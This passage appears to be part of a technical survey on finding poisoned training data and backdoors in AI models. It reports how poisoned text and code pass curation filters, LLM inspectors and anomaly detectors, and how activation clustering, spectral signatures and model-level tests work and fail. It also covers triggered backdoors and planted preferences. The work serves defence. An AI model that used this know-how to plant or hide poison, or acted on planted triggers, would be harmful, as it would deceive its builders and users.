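The estimates of 500,000 hidden bits in a photograph and 27 in a table row assume that a person inspects the item. People inspect at most a tiny fraction of the items in the largest training sets. A language model may train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 working years to read them all.

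Reading a random sample is unlikely to turn up poisoned documents if they are rare. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens come from 10 billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A random sample of one million documents would have about a 2.5% chance of including a poisoned one, and would take one person nearly 38 years to read. For an even chance, the sample would need about 28 million documents, which would take more than 1,000 years to read.

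### What one person can check

How much a reviewer can check in a year depends heavily on the kind of data. The time per function in the table is the slowest average from the test in which Yang and colleagues asked three software engineers to find poisoned code. The other times are assumptions.

| Item | Time to check | Number checked in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 5 seconds | 1.4 million |
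| Function | 20 seconds | 360,000 |
| Page of 500 words | 2 minutes | 60,000 |
| Hour of speech | 1 hour | 2,000 |
| Table of 1,000 rows, compared with source records | 17 hours | 120 |

A quick check can miss a lot. A person can spot a false caption in five seconds but may never see a change of one brightness level in an image, however long they look. Comparing a table with its source records is slow but finds nearly every edited value.

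Each sample had 375 functions, about 5% of them poisoned. One engineer reported noticing the same error-handling statement for the third time, then using the editor's search function to find every other copy. In the sample with renamed variables, there was no repeated text to search for, and the same engineer ended up marking messy code as suspicious. On average, about 97% of the functions the three engineers flagged in that sample were clean.

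Reviewers could detect the poison by noticing repetition because poisoned documents were common. If only 250 of 10 billion documents contained the same statement, a reviewer would have to read about 120 million documents, on average, to see it three times.

### Poison Fountain

Automated filters can process every document. A typical curation pipeline for web text extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, applies rules about length, symbols and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier that scores writing quality.

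In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany published a test of four public pipelines on the output of tools used against AI crawlers. One of these tools, a service called Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which produces a new document each time. The researchers collected 2,000 of these documents in August 2026.

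Three of the researchers read a sample of 322 documents, looking for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused functions. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. One program was valid but had two branches swapped, so it discarded values it should have saved. A fluent news report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist.

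The code pipeline, built for the StarCoder2 model, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Among the audited code samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

Results for text varied much more. The table compares the share of documents that three pipelines kept.

| Documents | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
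| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and the FineWeb and DCLM-baseline pipelines also removed nearly all of the real documentation. Their low figures therefore don't show that the pipelines recognised the errors. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Unfiltered web pages did worse under C4 and FineWeb largely because only 28.1% of them were in English.

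### Why filters check form

A program can count symbols or repeated lines without any knowledge of the subject. It would need information about Python releases to reject a claim about Python 3.20, which does not exist, and it would have to work out what the code should do to find two reversed branches. Rules about form miss these errors because the incorrect text is as long, fluent and well punctuated as the correct text.

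Quality classifiers have a similar weakness, because they learn from substitutes for quality, such as how educational a page seems. DCLM-baseline's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain texts good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. A perplexity filter would also favour the poison, which had a median perplexity of 31, versus 42 for FineWeb's real web text.

Zhang and colleagues showed how much a text's form affects filtering. They ran pages of meaningless generated text, similar to those in a crawler tarpit, through FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 91.9% of them. When they removed the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, the pipeline kept only 16.4%, although the text was just as meaningless.

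Checking whether each function in a program exists would catch one kind of defect, but it would not distinguish Poison Fountain code from real code. Poison Fountain code referred to nonexistent names in Python's standard library 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for real code. Searching for known errors would not help either, because each confirmed defect appeared only once in the 2,000 documents.

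The researchers also ran three published attacks through the filters, because experiments had already shown that these could change a model. The attacks used film reviews with a rare trigger word, the poisoned code files from TrojanPuzzle, and conversations that teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The survival rates of the poisoned items and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some filters accepted the poisoned items more often. In the conversations, for example, a long, fluent answer had replaced a brief refusal, and the filters' length rules favour longer text.

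Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so how much harm it does is unknown. They found only 14 of its documents in six months of Common Crawl archives. StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so Poison Fountain's code would have to reach those first. Still, the study shows that passing a pipeline is very weak evidence that a document is correct.

### From a web comment to a training set

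Training-data pipelines discard most web pages, so an attacker who posts something online can't count on it reaching a model. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues introduced HALFLIFE, which estimates the chance that a post will reach a model by multiplying together the shares of pages that get through each stage. They applied it to comments on other people's websites.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
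|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

In one experiment, researchers replaced comments in archived web pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters from Dolma 3. They did not post anything on real websites. Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. The filters score the whole page, so a 40-word comment makes little difference to the score of a 1,000-word page.

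At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. The filters therefore remove about 95% of the poison that reaches them, but the attack remains practical.

Graf and colleagues compare this with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. But those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, and the comments only about 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as many tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough.

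Their own training experiments, which tested a preference for one company over another, give a better idea of the effect. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's company than to the same text with the names swapped.

| Share of poisoned tokens | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
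| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest dose clearly changed the model after pretraining, but fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed most of the effect. When the poison had a less conspicuous format, without labels for the question and answer, no measurable effect remained in this model. By contrast, the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in coding agents survived three stages of clean training.

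Some companies have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to influence the model's opinions.

The 0.13% estimate covers only one public pipeline, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently. It also does not account for websites that block automated posts in ways an archived page does not show. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, or comparing copies of the page from different dates and giving new comments extra scrutiny.

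### Language models as inspectors

A language model can read far more text than people can. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, checking 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million. A large AI company could afford this, so accuracy is a more serious obstacle than cost.

Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the definitions of defects that the human reviewers had used. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 among the three human reviewers and ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 between the models and the human labels.

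The best models agreed with the human reviewers on 80% of documents. Marking every document as defective would have produced 68% agreement, since 68% were defective. Three models came close to the correct overall defect rate, but partly by flagging the wrong documents. All six models flagged broken logic and misused functions less often than the human reviewers did. Finding these errors often requires following the whole document, whereas a nonexistent function or a false fact may be visible in a single line.

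The six models included a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini, and none was among the strongest available by the end of that year. A stronger model, or one that could run the code and look up facts, might do considerably better.

Even a capable inspector can miss most of the examples in some poisoned datasets. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini to screen several such datasets. It found every example that contained a conspicuous trigger word. Given a description of the attack, it also found every example in two other datasets, one designed to make a model imitate Hitler. But in their own dataset, which passes on an opinion through ordinary concise answers, it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, even when told how the attack worked and what it targeted. One example in that dataset correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

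When the same model was given no description of the attack, it flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 780 million out of 10 billion clean documents.

### Anomaly detectors on text

Anomaly detectors look for text that differs from the rest of a dataset, so they don't need a definition of a defect. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested three of them in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, using an attack on a company that fine-tunes a model on its users' conversations. The attacker contributes examples that make the finished model reveal other users' questions. In one test, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions the attacker could extract almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

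The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. They ran each of three detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together. In five of these nine tests, the detector found none of the poisoned examples. They also had a language model judge the quality and safety of each example.

| Inspector | Share of poison found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned | F1 score |
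|---|---|---|---|
| Best anomaly detector, responses only | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| Language model | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns, and a perfect inspector would score 1. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so flagging a random 2% of all examples would score about 0.02. The language model scored barely higher.

In the poisoned examples, the user asks for a question about a topic and the response is an ordinary mathematics question. Neither the request nor the response contains anything false or harmful. The best detector probably worked on responses because a response that is a question stands out slightly among thousands that are solutions.

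These results may overstate how hard the poison was to find. The poisoned requests all followed one template, and the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. A simple search for repeated requests might have done better than any method they tested, at least until an attacker varied the wording.

### Finding poisoned items as a group

Two older methods use the trained model to look for poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained model gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it does so because it detects the sticker. Its activations, or internal values, may therefore differ between the two groups.

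Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, has five steps.

1. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data.
2. The defender runs every training item through the model and records the activations in its last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. For each label, the defender condenses these activations to about ten numbers per item.
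4. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the items with that label into two groups, making each group as compact as possible.
5. The defender decides whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean items usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. Poisoned items formed a smaller group whose size matched their share of the data. A more reliable check was to train a second model without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If it classified the "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, their labels were probably false.

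Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start with a trained model and examine one label at a time. They find the direction in which the activations of the label's items vary most. If the poisoned items are far enough from the clean ones, this direction points roughly from one group to the other. Each item's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the items with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned items expected, and trains a new model on the rest.

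Both methods depend on how far apart the groups are and how common the poison is. Let p be the share of poison among the items with one label, d the distance between the centres of the two groups, and σ the typical spread of items within a group. If the clean items form a bell curve of equal width in every direction, k-means separates the poison from the rest only if

p(1 − p)d² > (2/π)σ²

Otherwise it cuts the clean items in half, because that gives more compact groups. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if d² is at least 6σ²/p. The table gives the distances these two formulas require.

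| Poison among items with the label | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7σ | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 8.0σ | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 25σ | 77σ |

Spectral signatures often work at shorter distances than the guarantee requires. But in both columns, poison that is 100 times rarer has to be ten times as far from the clean items, which makes low poison rates difficult for both methods.

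### Where the two methods worked

The original tests of activation clustering used poison that was fairly common and had obviously false labels. The method was almost perfectly accurate on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews when between 10% and 33% of the items with the target label were poisoned. Its accuracy depended on using the model's activations. When Chen and colleagues applied the same algorithm to the pixels of the digits, with 10% poison, it was right only 58.6% of the time.

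Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned pictures, 5% of those with the target label, the trigger worked about 90% of the time. After they removed the suspicious pictures and retrained the model, the trigger worked about as rarely as in a model trained only on clean pictures. Some of their triggers were a single coloured pixel. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering fails on single-pixel triggers in the same dataset because the activations of poisoned and clean pictures are too similar.

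A defence that works on one image dataset may fail on another. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), spectral signatures were the best of the established defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs.

These filters also largely failed when the trigger did not appear in the training pictures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests with 800 pictures per category, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 pictures, and in most tests none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had told it which category to examine. The poisoned pictures had correct labels and activations close to those of clean ones, so they did not form a separate group.

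For speech, *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports poor results for both.

| Method | Poisoned recordings removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |

Spectral signatures removed most of the poison but made no practical difference, presumably because enough remained to teach the model the trigger.

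How well filters detect poisoned code depends on the trigger and the poison rate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures found most of the functions whose trigger was unused code when 5% of the data was poisoned. At 0.5%, they found none of those in which the unused code varied. Activation clustering did badly at every rate tested. The smaller of its two groups usually contained more than a third of all functions, most of them clean.

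A filter's settings also affect how well it works. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* compared 28 combinations of settings and found that the usual ones were not the best in two thirds of the cases. In one case, the attack still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. As in the speech tests, the share of poison removed did not reliably predict whether the attack would still work. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't test which settings stop it.

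In tables, spectral signatures separated rows with simple triggers from clean rows in tests by Pleiter and colleagues, but missed most of the poisoned rows that Tajalli and colleagues created with CatBack.

The film reviews in the 2018 test had labels and a fixed trigger phrase. Most pretraining text has no labels, so neither method can divide it by label as designed. Draganov and colleagues adapted both methods to their fine-tuning data by using a separate model to represent each example. When they filtered the data with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 Mini named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 72% of answers, compared with 66% when they removed a tenth of the examples at random. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the filter had no clean examples to compare them with.

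### Checks on the trained model

Testing the finished model doesn't require finding the poisoned items, and it can reveal the combined effect of examples that look harmless individually. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour Ronald Reagan, asked them direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong with the answers. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the tests on the poisoned models and 30% of those on a clean one. A single flagged test is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, but repeated tests would soon distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one.

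Their other checks were less successful. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another at length, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as the clean one. The researchers also supplied the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", for the model to finish, with mixed results.

All these checks became less reliable when the researchers planted a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never use it. If the trigger is a fixed 20-bit pattern, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it.

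For image classifiers, a defender can search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, one of the methods compared in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, calculates for each category the smallest change that would make the model put every picture in that category. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a trigger. A defender can check a short list of categories this way, but a language model can produce any text, so the defender would also have to guess the planted behaviour. The method may also miss a trigger spread faintly over the whole picture, because it is not a small patch.

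Examining a model's internals may reveal more than examining its answers. Hadley and Gultepe describe earlier work that exposed a planted preference by comparing a model's activations before and after subliminal training. In their own tests, they found some sign of the preference before training in the gradients, which indicate how the data would change the model. This worked for teachers created with a steering vector, but they did not establish that it works for teachers that were simply given an instruction.

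A model's builders also have to decide what to do when a check finds a problem. In the experiments with handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues corrected the labels of the poisoned pictures and continued training on them, which removed the backdoor after 14 passes through those pictures. Training again from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The shorter repair required a list of the poisoned pictures, which a test of the model's answers does not provide.
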